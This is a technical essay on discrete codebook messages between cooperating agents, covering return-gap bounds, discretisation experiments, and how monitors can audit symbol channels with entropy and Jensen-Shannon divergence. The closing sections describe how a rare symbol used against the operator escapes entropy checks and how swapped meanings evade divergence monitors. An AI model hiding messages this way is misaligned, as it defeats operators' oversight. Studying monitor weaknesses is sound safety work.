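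They also computed the loss from ignoring this in a small family of exactly solvable problems. The best code earned 1.0, and a code designed to reconstruct the state earned 0.9064 at the same rate. Communication was worth 0.20 in total, so the second code lost 47% of that value. They point out that this percentage depends on the parameters of the problems, but a code that uses bits on irrelevant detail can always be improved.

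Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, connect missing bits to lost reward with Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. Let H be the uncertainty, in bits, about which action is best, after the receiver has used everything it knows. If there are |A| actions, the chance of picking a wrong one is at least

(H − 1) / log₂|A|.

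Suppose eight actions are equally likely to be best, and the receiver gets one bit. Two bits of uncertainty remain, which implies that the receiver errs at least a third of the time. The actual minimum is three quarters, because two symbols can point to only two of the eight actions. If every wrong action loses at least 0.6, the one-third bound implies an average loss of at least 0.2 per decision. Amoh and colleagues use this argument for agents that can't communicate at all, but it also applies to a narrow channel. H measures only uncertainty about the best action, so losing the battery level doesn't increase it.

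### A guarantee from action values

*RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023) proves an upper limit on the return gap. It starts from action values Q*(o, a), the return the agents can expect if they take action a in situation o and then act with full information. For each observation the sender might make, it lists the action values for every observation the receivers might have and every available action. It weights each value by how likely the receivers' observation is and treats the list as a vector.

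The sender's observations then have to be sorted into groups, one for each symbol. Let ε be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between each observation's vector and the average vector of its group. The theorem is

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ O(√ε · n · Q_max).

J(π*) is the average return when every agent sees all the observations, and J(π) is the best return when each agent sees its own observation and the others' symbols. There are n agents, Q_max is the length of the longest vector, and the O notation omits a constant.

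The proof has five steps:

1. Replace one agent's observation with its symbol and leave everything else as it was. The loss is the average amount by which the best action for each observation beats the action the agents now take.
2. The agents have to respond in the same way to every observation in a group. One option is the response that is best for the group's average vector. The loss is therefore no more than the average of the best values minus the best value of the average.
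3. Split each vector into a part that points along the group's average and a part at right angles to it. The first parts average out to the group's average vector, so they cause no loss.
4. The part at right angles has length ‖Q‖ sin θ. Since the cosine distance is 1 − cos θ, sin θ is at most √(2ε) for a vector at distance ε. This is where the square root comes from.
5. Repeat this for each of the n agents, which gives the factor n.

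The theorem assumes finitely many observations and actions, although Chen and colleagues describe ways to extend it to continuous ones. It also assumes that the message depends only on what the sender currently observes. It compares the best possible policies for the information each uses, so it doesn't cover agents that fail to learn those policies. Learning can reverse the theorem's order in practice, and in some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents with symbols earned more than agents trained on full observations.

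The limit also works in only one direction: a small ε guarantees a small loss, but the loss may be large or small when ε is large. Suppose two observations give the action values (10, 0) and (10, 9). The vectors are about 42 degrees apart, but the first action is best for both, so the observations can share a symbol without any loss.

### One bit for four observations

Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small game. A sender observes 1, 2, 3 or 4. A receiver observes X or Y and chooses between actions a and b. All observations are equally likely. When the receiver observes X, the payoffs are:

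| Sender observes | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 16.1 |

With full information, the receiver takes the larger number in each row, which averages 34.45 when it observes X and 43.85 when it observes Y, for an overall return of 39.15. With no message, it must choose one action for X and one for Y, and the return is 33.325.

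With one bit, the sender can use two symbols. The vectors for observations 1 and 3 are close together, at a cosine distance of 0.03, and so are those for 2 and 4, at 0.02. The sender therefore uses one symbol for 1 and 3 and the other for 2 and 4.

If the receiver observes X and gets the first symbol, action a totals 53.2 + 58.5 = 111.7 over the two possibilities, and action b totals 42.9 + 64.0 = 106.9. The receiver chooses a, which loses 5.5 whenever the sender observed 3. After the second symbol it chooses b, which loses 3.3 whenever the sender observed 2. The average for X falls to 32.25. For Y, the grouping loses nothing. The overall return is 38.05, so the gap is 1.10, and one bit recovers 81% of what communication could add.

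Chen and colleagues print different totals, with the return falling from 39.1375 to 38.775, a gap of about 0.36. Their working contains addition errors, such as 117.5 for 53.2 + 58.5. These errors don't change the grouping or the receiver's choices, but the correct gap is three times as large as the printed one.

If the receiver always observed X, the sender could do better by grouping 1 with 2, for which action a is better, and 3 with 4, for which b is better. This grouping would lose no reward when the receiver observes X, but it would lose some when the receiver observes Y. The sender doesn't know which of the two the receiver observes, so it has to choose one grouping for both.

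### How averaging can cancel a distinction

The receiver's situation can matter much more than this. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of sender observation and two receiver contexts. To make it concrete, suppose the sender knows whether the target is to the east or the west, and the receiver is facing north or south and can turn right or left. The table gives the value of turning right, then the value of turning left.

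| | Target in the east | Target in the west |
|---|---|---|
| Listener faces north | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Listener faces south | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Averaging over the listener's two directions removes the difference between "east" and "west", which is the only distinction worth sending. A method that compares these averages would therefore give both messages the same symbol. The listener would then have to guess, for an expected value of 0, whereas with separate symbols it would earn 1 every time.

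Sun and colleagues avoid this by measuring differences within each context and adding them up afterwards. Suppose two groups have weights v₁ and v₂ and average values μ₁ and μ₂ for a particular context and action. Giving them the same symbol adds

(v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)) · (μ₁ − μ₂)²

to the distortion. The differences are squared before they are added, so opposite signs can't cancel. In the example, each combination of target, direction and action has a weight of 1/8. Each of the four direction-action pairs adds 1/16 × 4 = 1/4, so merging the symbols costs 1 in total. (Their figure gives 2, which doesn't match the weights they define.)

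They also subtract the average over actions from every list of values, so that only the differences between actions count. Without this step, a large constant can hide a disagreement. If every outcome were worth 100 more, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would become (101, 99) and (99, 101), and their cosine distance would fall from 2, the maximum, to 0.0002, even though the listener would still lose just as much by guessing.

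Sun and colleagues' objection about cancellation applies to methods that average over the receiver's observations. In their own ablation, averaging over the receiver's context removed 83% of the benefit of communication. They attribute the flaw to earlier methods that group observations by value, including RGMComm, but RGMComm as published doesn't average in this way. The theorem of Chen and colleagues lists the values for each of the receiver's observations side by side. In the compass example, the vectors would be (½, −½, −½, ½) for east and (−½, ½, ½, −½) for west, which point in opposite directions. Their algorithm also keeps the receivers' observations separate, although it samples only the most common ones.

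### Using what the receiver already knows

In the compass example, a listener that receives the symbol for "east" turns right if it is facing north and left if it is facing south. The speaker doesn't need to know which way the listener is facing, because the listener combines the symbol with its own information. Sun and colleagues compare this to Wyner-Ziv coding, named after a 1976 result by Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv on compression when the receiver has side information that the sender can't see.

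Suppose a speaker wants to report a whole number from 0 to 15, which would normally take 4 bits. The listener already knows that the number is one of four consecutive numbers, such as 6, 7, 8 and 9, but the speaker doesn't know which four. The speaker can send only the remainder after dividing the number by 4, which takes 2 bits. Any four consecutive numbers have different remainders, so the listener can always identify the right one. If the number is 9, the speaker sends 1. That symbol also stands for 1, 5 and 13, but the listener has already ruled those out.

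Wyner and Ziv worked out the lowest rate for a given distortion in this setting. If U is the encoded message, X the source and Y the side information, the rate is the minimum of

I(X;U) − I(Y;U),

over all messages from which the receiver, using Y, can reach the required distortion. The second term is the part of the message that the receiver could have predicted, so the sender doesn't have to pay for it. The result concerns long blocks of data that the sender encodes together. RAVEN borrows the principle for single symbols and measures the error in action values. By its merge cost, two observations can share a symbol for free if they never occur in the same receiver context, just as 1, 5, 9 and 13 can share a remainder. Someone who reads only the symbols lacks the side information that tells them apart.

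Sun and colleagues sort the receiver's observations into 12 conditions, since most observations would have too few samples to estimate the values if each were its own context. In most tasks, they also sort the sender's observations into 12 types. They then check all 611,501 ways to divide 12 types among four symbols and keep the one with the lowest distortion. The conditions are needed only to choose this division, and the receiver uses its full observation once the system is running.

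They also prove a limit on the loss from a single decision:

loss ≤ 2ε_Q + s√(|A|·R) + ε_rec + 2Bq.

The second term is the loss from compression. R is the average squared error that remains in the receiver's action values after it uses the symbol and everything it can see, |A| is the number of actions, and s is a scale factor. The other terms cover errors in the estimated action values (ε_Q), a receiver that chooses worse than it could (ε_rec), and a sender that picks the wrong symbol with probability q. B is an upper bound on payoffs.

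If east and west share a symbol in the compass example, R is 1 and there are two actions. With s = 1 and no other mistakes, the limit on the loss is √2 (about 1.41), and the actual loss is 1. With separate symbols, both the limit and the loss are zero. This kind of distortion limits the loss because it measures errors in the values the receiver uses to choose an action.

### Losses over time, and messages a receiver can't use

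A lost detail can affect more than one decision. Chauhan and Bera follow the error in what the agents jointly believe about the state. Let δ be the most error that compression adds at each step, and let ρ limit the share of the old error that survives the next observation. The error then satisfies

e_t ≤ ρ·e_{t−1} + δ.

If ρ is one half, the error never exceeds 2δ, because new observations keep correcting old mistakes. If ρ is 1, it can grow to tδ after t steps. Under the paper's conditions, the total reward lost grows in proportion to the length of the task in the first case, and with the square of the length in the worst case. In small problems solved numerically, the loss grew roughly as the length to the power of 1.08 and 2.01, respectively. The second figure comes from a problem in which a failure is never repaired. The same codebook could therefore lose much more reward when the listener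 can't recover from its mistakes than when it can.

The calculations so far assume that the receiver makes the best use of the message. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, study language-model agents for which this assumption fails. One agent has a lot of context and sends a short message to another, which has to act. The message is Bayes-sufficient if the full context would add no information about the right action. The paper proves that, however strong the compression, there are tasks and receivers for which the full context leads to no errors while a Bayes-sufficient message leads to errors almost half the time. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the message contains the information, but in a form that the receiver can't decode.

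In their experiments, short messages between the same two models raised the receiver's accuracy from 0.633 to 0.775 on one benchmark and lowered it from 0.889 to 0.653 on another, compared with no message. Changing a codebook could similarly lower accuracy. If an operator rearranged the entries after training, the new symbols could contain everything the listener needs, but the listener would still have to learn how to respond to them.

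### The information bottleneck

Designers who want a message to keep only what matters often use the information bottleneck, an objective that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced around 2000. In Farooq and Iqbal's version, S is what the agents observe, M the messages and R the reward, and training should minimise

I(S;M) − β·I(M;R).

The first term penalises every bit that the messages reveal about the observations. The second favours messages that help predict the reward, and β sets its weight. When β is zero, the best message is the same whatever the agents see. As β grows, the best messages include more detail, starting with the detail that predicts the reward best per bit.

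But a message can predict the reward without helping anyone earn it. Suppose the speaker can see fog that slows the listener down on every route. A symbol for fog predicts a low reward, so the objective favours sending it, even though the listener would take the same route without it. The fog would not affect RAVEN's distortion if it lowered the value of every action equally.

Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, give rate, distortion and reward a term each. Their agents maximise

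λ_U·U − λ_I·E[d(X, X̂)] − λ_C·I(X;C),

where U is success at the task, d is the squared error when a decoder reconstructs the speaker's input X, and C is the message. In a game about colours, a higher penalty on I(X;C) made the agents merge neighbouring categories such as yellow and orange. In navigation tasks, a higher penalty also reduced the reward. A greater weight on reconstruction helped the agents learn faster. So low distortion can be useful even when reward is the final goal, and a message that describes the input well may also serve for a task the agents haven't met yet.

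### The preservation ratio

Farooq and Iqbal apply their bottleneck to the continuous vector Z, before the codebook replaces it. To check how much the replacement loses, they compute a preservation ratio:

I(S;M) / I(S;Z).

A ratio of 1 would mean that the symbols carry as much information about the observations as the vectors did. The reported ratios are about 0.85 to 0.95, with 0.88 for the 16-entry codebook.

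Farooq and Iqbal estimate the numerator of this ratio, the information in the symbols, with a method based on counting. They estimate the denominator, the information in the vectors, with MINE, which trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs of observations and vectors from shuffled ones. The better the network does this, the higher the estimate. If the network is too small or poorly trained, the estimate will be too low and the ratio too high. Some of the errors might cancel if both estimates used the same method, but there is no reason to expect that here.

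The symbols have a reported entropy of 3.1 bits, so I(S;M) is at most 3.1 bits. For the ratio to be 0.88, I(S;Z) can't be more than about 3.5 bits, which is very little for a vector of 64 numbers that describes part of a grid with obstacles and targets. The true value may be this low, because the bottleneck penalises extra information in Z, or MINE may have missed most of the information. If the vectors really contained 10 bits, the ratio would be at most 0.31. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

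Even an exact ratio would not show the return gap, because it counts all bits equally. Suppose the vectors contain 3.5 bits, of which 0.4 come from an alarm that is on 8% of the time and is independent of everything else. A codebook could drop the alarm, keep the rest, and still have a ratio of about 0.89, but the listener would never know when the alarm was on.

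## What discretising costs in coordination

An experimenter could measure the loss from discretising directly by training the same agents twice on the same task, once with vectors as messages and once with symbols, and comparing the rewards. Few studies do this. Many compare symbols with no messages, which measures the value of communicating. Others compare a new system that sends symbols with an older one that sends vectors, but the two usually also differ in their networks and training.

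### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

Carmeli and colleagues come close to the ideal comparison. In three of their games, a sender describes an object, an image or a sentence, and a receiver picks it from a set of candidates. In the fourth, the receiver picks a sentence's category. The table gives the accuracy with the largest candidate set and a single vector or symbol per round.

| Game | Candidates | Continuous | Rounded | Gumbel-softmax |
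|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10,000 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Images | 100 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 13.2% |
| Sentences | 77 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 3.5% |
| Sentence categories | 77 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 25.8% |

Rounding did not harm coordination, but each rounded message could carry about 332 bits. The Gumbel-softmax sender chose one symbol out of 50 or 100, which is less than 7 bits. This lower capacity explains only part of its failure. Even when it could send six symbols in a row, enough for a million different messages, it identified only 15.2% of the objects. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a network to produce sequences of discrete symbols.

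Their most relevant result for a small codebook comes from the category game. With messages of ten binary digits, the receiver was right 91% of the time, one percentage point below the best result. Naming one of 77 categories takes 6.3 bits, so ten bits were enough.

Li and colleagues built a network that can send either a symbol or the vector from which it picks the symbol. In one task, five agents come from a pool of 20 or 100. Each knows only its own number, and the team scores best if all five pull different levers. Vectors did better than symbols. Larger vocabularies generally helped, even though 20 symbols are enough to name everyone in the smaller pool, but performance fell when one-hot messages had more than 128 positions. In a second task, at least two predators have to close in on a prey together. Vectors did well there too, but 32-bit strings matched them.

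These experiments may understate how much discretising messages harms coordination. According to the published equations, each agent also receives attention weights, real numbers that set how strongly it weighs each teammate's message. The network calculates these weights partly from the teammates' observations and feeds them into the agent's choice of action. So some continuous information about teammates reaches the agent even in the discrete condition.

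Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared five ways to train a channel of bits on one network. They had no continuous baseline, so their results show only how much the training method matters. In one game, five agents each get a number from 0 to 255 and must decide whether all the numbers are the same. The plain straight-through estimator earned a reward of 4.97 out of 5, and the other methods earned between 4.59 and 4.76. In an easier version with ten agents, where the environment flipped a random bit in half the messages, the plain straight-through estimator earned 5.1 out of 10, about as much as guessing, while the others earned at least 9.8. It also came last in the task with the speaker and the coloured landmarks.

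In their longer 2023 study, Vanneste and colleagues found that only their own method, which combines added noise with real bits, never failed. Agents that do badly with symbols may therefore have been trained with the wrong method for the task.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of symbols from none to 32 in a predator-prey task and found that the agents' reward rose with the number of symbols. With two symbols, the reward was close to that of agents trained on everyone's observations, and with more than four it was higher. A rival system with continuous messages scored lower, but it used a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discretising.

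### Search and rescue with a 16-entry codebook

Farooq and Iqbal tested their codebook in a simulated rescue. Four agents search a 20-by-20 grid for three to five targets among obstacles, some of which move. Each agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. The results are averages over eight training runs, but the paper gives no spread for the version without penalties.

| System | Success | Bits per episode |
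|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Continuous messages with an information bottleneck | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Full communication | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Codebook, no penalties for sending | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| Codebook, two penalties for sending | 38.8% | 800 |

In the main comparison, the codebook system in the last row succeeded more often and used 71% fewer bits than full communication, in which agents share their complete observations. The codebook system also had a somewhat larger network, so Farooq and Iqbal trained a full-communication system of the same size, which reached a success rate of 36.1%.

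But unlike full communication, the codebook system also has a gate that decides when to send, and two penalties that discourage sending, one in the reward and one in the training loss. Without the penalties, it had the same success rate as full communication. The advantage of 3.6 points therefore appears to come from learning when to stay silent. A system with continuous messages could also have a gate and penalties.

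The bit counts are also hard to interpret. A vector of 64 numbers takes 2,048 bits, so with 2,616 bits per episode the whole team could send little more than one such vector. Either the agents in the information-bottleneck baseline hardly communicated, or their messages were much shorter than the vectors that the codebook replaces.

Another ablation varied codebook size. Success was 36.2% at 600 bits per episode, 38.8% at 800 and 39.1% at 1,201. If the agents sent about 200 messages per episode each time, these bit counts correspond to codebooks of 8, 16 and 64 entries. The last increase raised success by only 0.3 points, while results varied by more than 2 points between training runs. Beyond 16 entries, either the agents had little more to tell each other or they failed to learn how to use the extra symbols.

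Larger teams may need more codebook entries. With the same 16 entries, success fell from 45.2% for two agents to 31.8% for eight. Farooq and Iqbal list a saturated codebook as one possible reason, along with harder coordination and less overlap between what the agents see. Also training teams of each size with continuous messages would show how much of the decline is due to the codebook.

### Two bits per message

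Sun and colleagues tested RAVEN, their method for choosing symbols by the receiver's action values, with four symbols and a delay of one step. RAVEN has an offline version, which learns from a teacher network with access to every agent's inputs, and an online version, which learns without a teacher.

They tested the online version on a predator-prey task in which three agents on a 5-by-5 grid have to reach the prey together within 20 steps. Each agent sees only the squares next to it. The agents succeeded 53.2% of the time without messages, and 96.0% of the time with a two-bit message per step and the same underlying network. This is strong evidence that two bits can be valuable, but the size of the gain is uncertain. With five training runs, its 95% interval is 15.5 to 70.2 points. Some of the gap may come from unstable training, since the success rate without messages fell to between 10%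 and 14% partway through training before slowly recovering.

The experiment has no continuous condition, but one would be easy to add in the online version. During training, that version has a second branch that gives the receivers the senders' full internal vectors, so that the symbols can be trained to produce the same decisions. Letting the trained agents act on that branch would measure fairly directly what the four symbols lose.

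The offline version had the highest return in seven of eight navigation settings, where agents must reach goals that only a teammate knows. The simplest setting has two agents, each of which knows the other's goal. Returns are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

| System | Bits per message | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with all inputs | none needed | −8.52 |
| Offline RAVEN | 2 | −9.59 |
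| Same teacher, symbols learned by gradient | 2 | −14.49 |
| ExpoComm | 2,048 | −14.98 |
| CACOM | 24, plus an 8-bit request | −17.25 |
| SLIM, limited to four symbols | 2 | −18.81 |
| Same teacher, no messages | 0 | −19.27 |
| NDQ | 96 | −21.34 |

The first two rows and the row without messages give the best available estimate of the return gap. The return was 10.75 points higher with full information than with no messages, and two bits recovered 9.68 of those points, or 90%. The teacher's score is slightly inflated because Sun and colleagues measured it on the same episodes they used to select the teacher.

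Two bits help a lot here because each agent mainly needs to be told which landmark to go to. It doesn't need frequent updates either. When the senders produced a new symbol only every fourth step, the return changed by less than 0.01.

The table also shows how much the choice of symbols matters. In an ablation with ten training runs per variant, communication added 9.82 points. Choosing the symbols by values averaged over the receiver's situation lost 8.18 of these, the 83% loss described earlier. Learning the symbols by gradient lost 5.04, and continuing to train the sender after the codebook was finished lost 5.12. All three variants had the same two-bit limit, so a badly chosen or unstable code can lose several times as many points as the limit does.

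ExpoComm, NDQ and CACOM could send far more than two bits and still did worse. They learned from reward alone and used different networks, so their scores reflect those differences as well.

Sun and colleagues compared the online version of RAVEN with a variant of ExpoComm that sends 4,096 bits per message, on five StarCraft battles and three simpler games. RAVEN did better on five of the eight tasks and tied on one, while ExpoComm did better on the other two. On MMM2, the hardest battle, ExpoComm won 94.5% of the time and RAVEN 87.4%. In Spread, a game where agents have to cover several landmarks, ExpoComm scored −26.8 and RAVEN −29.0. The gap on MMM2 is smaller than the variation between RAVEN's training runs, but the gap on Spread is several times larger than that variation. Small messages could explain either gap, but ExpoComm's network also has about five times as many parameters.

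### When a smaller message also shrinks the agent

Comparisons between large and small messages can have another flaw. In many systems, an agent sends its teammates the same vector it uses to choose its own action. If an experimenter cuts this vector from 64 numbers to four, both the teammates and the agent have less information to act on, so the return may fall even if the teammates never needed the missing numbers. In *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) set out to remove this flaw.

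Their system, SLIM, has a separate encoder for messages, so the agent keeps its full internal vector however short the message is. To compare systems fairly, they define a communication budget β:

σ × k × d ≤ β,

where σ is the share of the team that an agent sends to, k is the number of rounds of messages per step, and d is the number of real numbers in a message. They trained SLIM and several older systems with budgets from 1 to 64, using four training runs for each.

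The older systems generally got worse as the budget shrank, some of them sharply. SLIM kept most of its performance even with one number per message, with a small drop in a task where cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction. This suggests that earlier studies attributed losses to the limited channel that were actually caused by impairing the agent itself. SLIM's separate encoder may not fully explain its results, because an older system called TarMAC also has one and still declined in every task except navigation. TarMAC's messages arrive a step late, while SLIM's arrive in time for the current action.

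One real number can still carry much more information than one symbol from a small codebook. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, and β doesn't account for this precision. So SLIM's results show that agents can do well with short messages, but not that four or 16 possible messages would be enough.

Sun and colleagues limited SLIM to four symbols, and its return of −18.81 was close to the −19.27 of agents that got no messages. But they also added a delay and left SLIM's settings at their defaults. Running SLIM with real-valued messages under the same conditions would have shown whether the symbol limit or one of these other conditions lowered the return.

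### Why symbols sometimes win

A listener that receives the speaker's full vector and has a copy of the codebook can look up the nearest entry itself and act exactly as it would have acted on the symbol. The best possible return with vectors is therefore at least as high as with symbols made from those vectors. When symbols do better in an experiment, the agents with vectors have not found their best policy.

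One reason may be that symbols are easier to learn from. A listener that receives one of four symbols gets many examples of each, whereas one that receives 64 real numbers almost never gets the same message twice and has to work out from limited experience which differences matter. Chen and colleagues explain their result this way, since their symbols summarise the action values that a critic has already learned and so give the listener a less noisy signal than the raw observations.

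In an experiment by Li and colleagues with walking robots, messages made of 16 real numbers worked best and messages made of four worked badly. Single symbols from a short list worked about as well as the better continuous messages. Four real numbers can carry far more bits than one such symbol, so a lack of bits can't explain why the four-number messages did badly.

Stable meanings also help, because the listener has to relearn how to respond whenever the sender changes its code. In the ablation by Sun and colleagues, freezing the sender preserved about half the value of communication. But freezing is a training choice, and an experimenter could also freeze a sender that transmits vectors.

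Often the discrete system has other advantages, such as the penalties in the rescue task or the teacher in RAVEN. A better-trained continuous system might match or outperform it. An operator who adds a codebook to a working system can't count on these gains, because the listener may already make good use of the vectors.

### Where the cost should be large

In most of the experiments with the smallest losses, the sender has to name one of a few options. Other tasks should be harder to do with a small codebook.

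Discrete symbols limit fine continuous control. Suppose a listener has to stop at a point on a 10-metre rail, and only the speaker can see the point. If the symbols divide the rail into K equal parts, the listener stops at the middle of the part the speaker signals and misses by 10/(4K) metres on average. The average miss is about 63 centimetres with four symbols and 16 centimetres with 16 symbols.

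If the point doesn't move, the speaker can use later messages to narrow down its location. Five messages with four possible symbols each allow 1,024 combinations, which reduces the average miss to about 2.4 millimetres. If the point jumps to a new place at every step, the listener can only locate it to the precision of a single symbol. The amount of precision lost therefore depends on how quickly the quantity being communicated changes compared with how often the agents can send messages.

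Li and colleagues tested a task of this kind, in which three two-legged robots with continuous observations and movements carry a long package together. Symbols from a short list did about as well as vectors, while bit-strings did worse, especially longer ones. This is encouraging for codebooks, since Liu's monitoring proposal leaves out tasks where robots handle an object together. But each robot also observes the package, so it can respond to a partner's stumble without any message. The attention weights also let some continuous information through.

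A large number of possible observations doesn't by itself require a large codebook. In the game where five agents each get a number from 0 to 255 and must say whether all the numbers are the same, Vanneste and colleagues gave each agent eight bits, enough to name its number exactly. Four symbols could do almost as well. Suppose each symbol stands for 64 of the numbers, and the agents answer "same" if all five symbols match. If the numbers are drawn independently in the rounds where they aren't all equal, the agents will wrongly answer "same" in only about 1 in 256 of those rounds.

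A small set of symbols limits coordination more when every variable affects the receiver's action. Suppose a listener has to set six two-position switches, and only the speaker knows the correct position of each. If each message is one of four symbols, it can specify two switches. The listener has to guess the other four, and gets all six right one time in 16. A vector with six coordinates, or a codebook with 64 entries, could specify all of them.

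The lever task of Li and colleagues has some of this structure, because an agent has to compare its own number with everyone else's to choose a different lever. Agents that sent vectors did better than agents that sent symbols. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the limit on bits, because vectors did better even when the vocabulary was large enough to name every agent.

When agents only pass a message along a long chain, symbols have an advantage over vectors because each agent can copy a symbol exactly, while small errors in a vector can accumulate. Symbols become a problem when each agent has to combine the message with its own observation and fit the result into one symbol.

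In a hypothetical example, ten agents are spaced along a road. Each sees how long its own stretch will take, adds this to the total it has received, and passes the new total on. The codebook has 16 entries, for totals of 0, 8, 16 minutes and so on up to 120, and each agent must send the entry nearest to its total. If every stretch takes three minutes, the first agent rounds 3 to 0. Every later agent then receives 0, adds 3, and also sends 0. The final message is 0 minutes, although the true total is 30. If the agents could pass on the exact total and round only at the end, the final message would be 32.

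Sun and colleagues don't test this in their ring tasks, because the agent that knows a teammate's goal sends messages directly to that teammate. They suggest relaying messages through several agents as a future extension. In their largest ring, with six agents, CACOM and ExpoComm did slightly better than the offline version of RAVEN. But removing all of RAVEN's messages lowered its return by only 0.41, so any loss in return from using small messages would be hard to measure on this task.

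### Reward, bandwidth and monitoring

All these studies aim for high reward, low bandwidth or both. None measures how well an outside observer could use the messages to detect agents working against the operator's interests. Some look at how symbols relate to behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that agents in a maze mostly sent label 1 near one valuable target, and that agents receiving it tended to move up. Farooq and Iqbal sorted their 16 symbols into four groups, such as messages about targets or obstacles. In both studies, the agents were cooperating on their assigned task and had no reward for hiding anything.

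The code that earns the most reward may also be harder to monitor. RAVEN's four symbols convey more because each receiver interprets them using its own observations, but a log of symbols doesn't include those observations.

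## What a monitor can measure once messages are symbols

Someone monitoring a codebook channel starts with a list that gives each message's symbol, as a number from 1 to K, and its time. This is enough to count symbols and compare one week with another. To find out whether the symbols relate to what the agents see or do, the monitor needs further records.

| Measure | What the monitor can estimate | Records needed |
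|---|---|---|
| Frequencies and entropy | Which symbols are in use, and how evenly | Symbols |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | How much the frequencies differ between two periods | Symbols |
| Transition frequencies | Which symbols tend to follow which | Symbols in order |
| Codebook drift | How far the codebook vectors have moved | Copies of the codebook |
| Purity and observer accuracy | How well symbols predict the listener's actions | Symbols and actions |
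| Mutual information | How much symbols reveal about a situation or an action | Symbols, with situations or actions |
| Causal influence | Whether a different symbol would change the action | A copy of the listener to experiment on |

### Frequencies and entropy

A table of symbol frequencies will show at once if symbol 7, unused for months, suddenly makes up a tenth of the traffic. The monitor can summarize the table by its entropy, which would quickly reveal an agent that repeats one message.

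High entropy proves little, since random symbols also produce it. Rare symbols barely affect entropy. Suppose a speaker sends symbol 7 once in 1,000 messages, only to guide the listener into the aisle the operator reserved. The symbol adds about 0.01 bits to the entropy, and 95% of 50-message windows don't contain it.

Estimated entropy also depends on the length of the window. A speaker that uses 32 symbols equally often has an entropy of 5 bits, but the estimate from a window of 50 messages averages about 4.5 bits, because by chance some symbols never come up and others come up too often. A monitor that compares a long window with a short one may therefore report a drop in entropy when nothing has changed.

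### Comparing two windows

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two histograms are. Let p_k and q_k be the shares of symbol k in the two windows, and let m_k be the average of p_k and q_k. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p_k ln(p_k/m_k) + ½ Σ q_k ln(q_k/m_k),

where a symbol with a share of zero adds nothing to that window's sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The JSD is 0 if the histograms are identical and ln 2, about 0.693 nats, if they have no symbol in common.

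Suppose a speaker sends only symbol 1 in the first window. In the second window, 70% of its messages are symbol 1, 20% are symbol 2 and 10% are symbol 3.

| Symbol | First window | Second window | Average | Term in first sum | Term in second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.163 | −0.136 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Total | | | | 0.163 | 0.072 |

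The JSD is half of 0.163 + 0.072, or 0.117 nats.

These shares come from Liu (2026), *Probing the Latent World*, which used a codebook of eight entries to turn videos into symbols. Archery videos almost always gave one symbol, while marching videos were spread over three. The published JSD for this pair is 0.343, which is the square root of 0.117. Both the divergence and its square root are in use, because the square root is a proper distance (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026, *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*). Anyone who copies a monitor's alarm threshold from other work has to check which of the two it refers to, and whether the unit is nats or bits.

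Before computing the JSD, Liu's scheme for monitoring agents smooths the histogram by adding a small number ε to every count:

p_k = (c_k + ε) / (n + Kε),

where c_k is the count of symbol k among n messages. This avoids zeros, which would make some other divergences infinite. The JSD doesn't need it, because m_k is above zero whenever either window contains the symbol. A very small ε has almost no effect, but a large one can hide real changes in short windows. If the windows in the example have ten messages each, adding 1 to every count lowers the JSD from 0.117 to 0.036. With 1,000 messages each, it only falls to 0.112.

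The JSD responds to any change in how often the speaker uses its symbols. It stays zero if two equally common symbols swap meanings, a weakness that Liu acknowledges.

### Sampling noise

Two windows from a speaker that hasn't changed will still have somewhat different histograms. The average JSD between them follows from a short calculation:

1. Write p_k = m_k + d_k and q_k = m_k − d_k, and expand the logarithms for small d_k. Symbol k then contributes about d_k²/(2m_k), which equals (p_k − q_k)²/(8m_k).
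2. Let r_k be the true share of symbol k, which is the same in both windows. With n independent messages per window, the average of (p_k − q_k)² is 2r_k(1 − r_k)/n.
3. Replace m_k by r_k, which it is close to in a large sample. Symbol k then contributes (1 − r_k)/(4n) on average. The shares add up to 1, so the sum over K symbols is (K − 1)/(4n).

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the whole distribution of the JSD for use in monitoring credit-risk models. For two windows of n messages, the JSD behaves like 1/(4n) times a chi-squared variable with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of K − 1 squared standard normal variables. That sum averages K − 1, so the average JSD is again (K − 1)/(4n). *Nonparametric likelihood-free inference with Jensen-Shannon divergence for simulator-based models with categorical output*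 (2022) sets out the general rule behind this, that many divergences become multiples of the chi-squared divergence when two distributions are close.

With 32 symbols and 50 messages per window, the expected JSD from chance alone is 31/200, or about 0.155 nats. That is more than a fifth of the maximum and higher than the 0.117 nats in the example above, where the speaker's behaviour had changed. The chi-squared formula implies that one comparison in twenty would exceed 0.225 nats by chance. A monitor with its alarm set at 0.15 nats would often raise false alarms.

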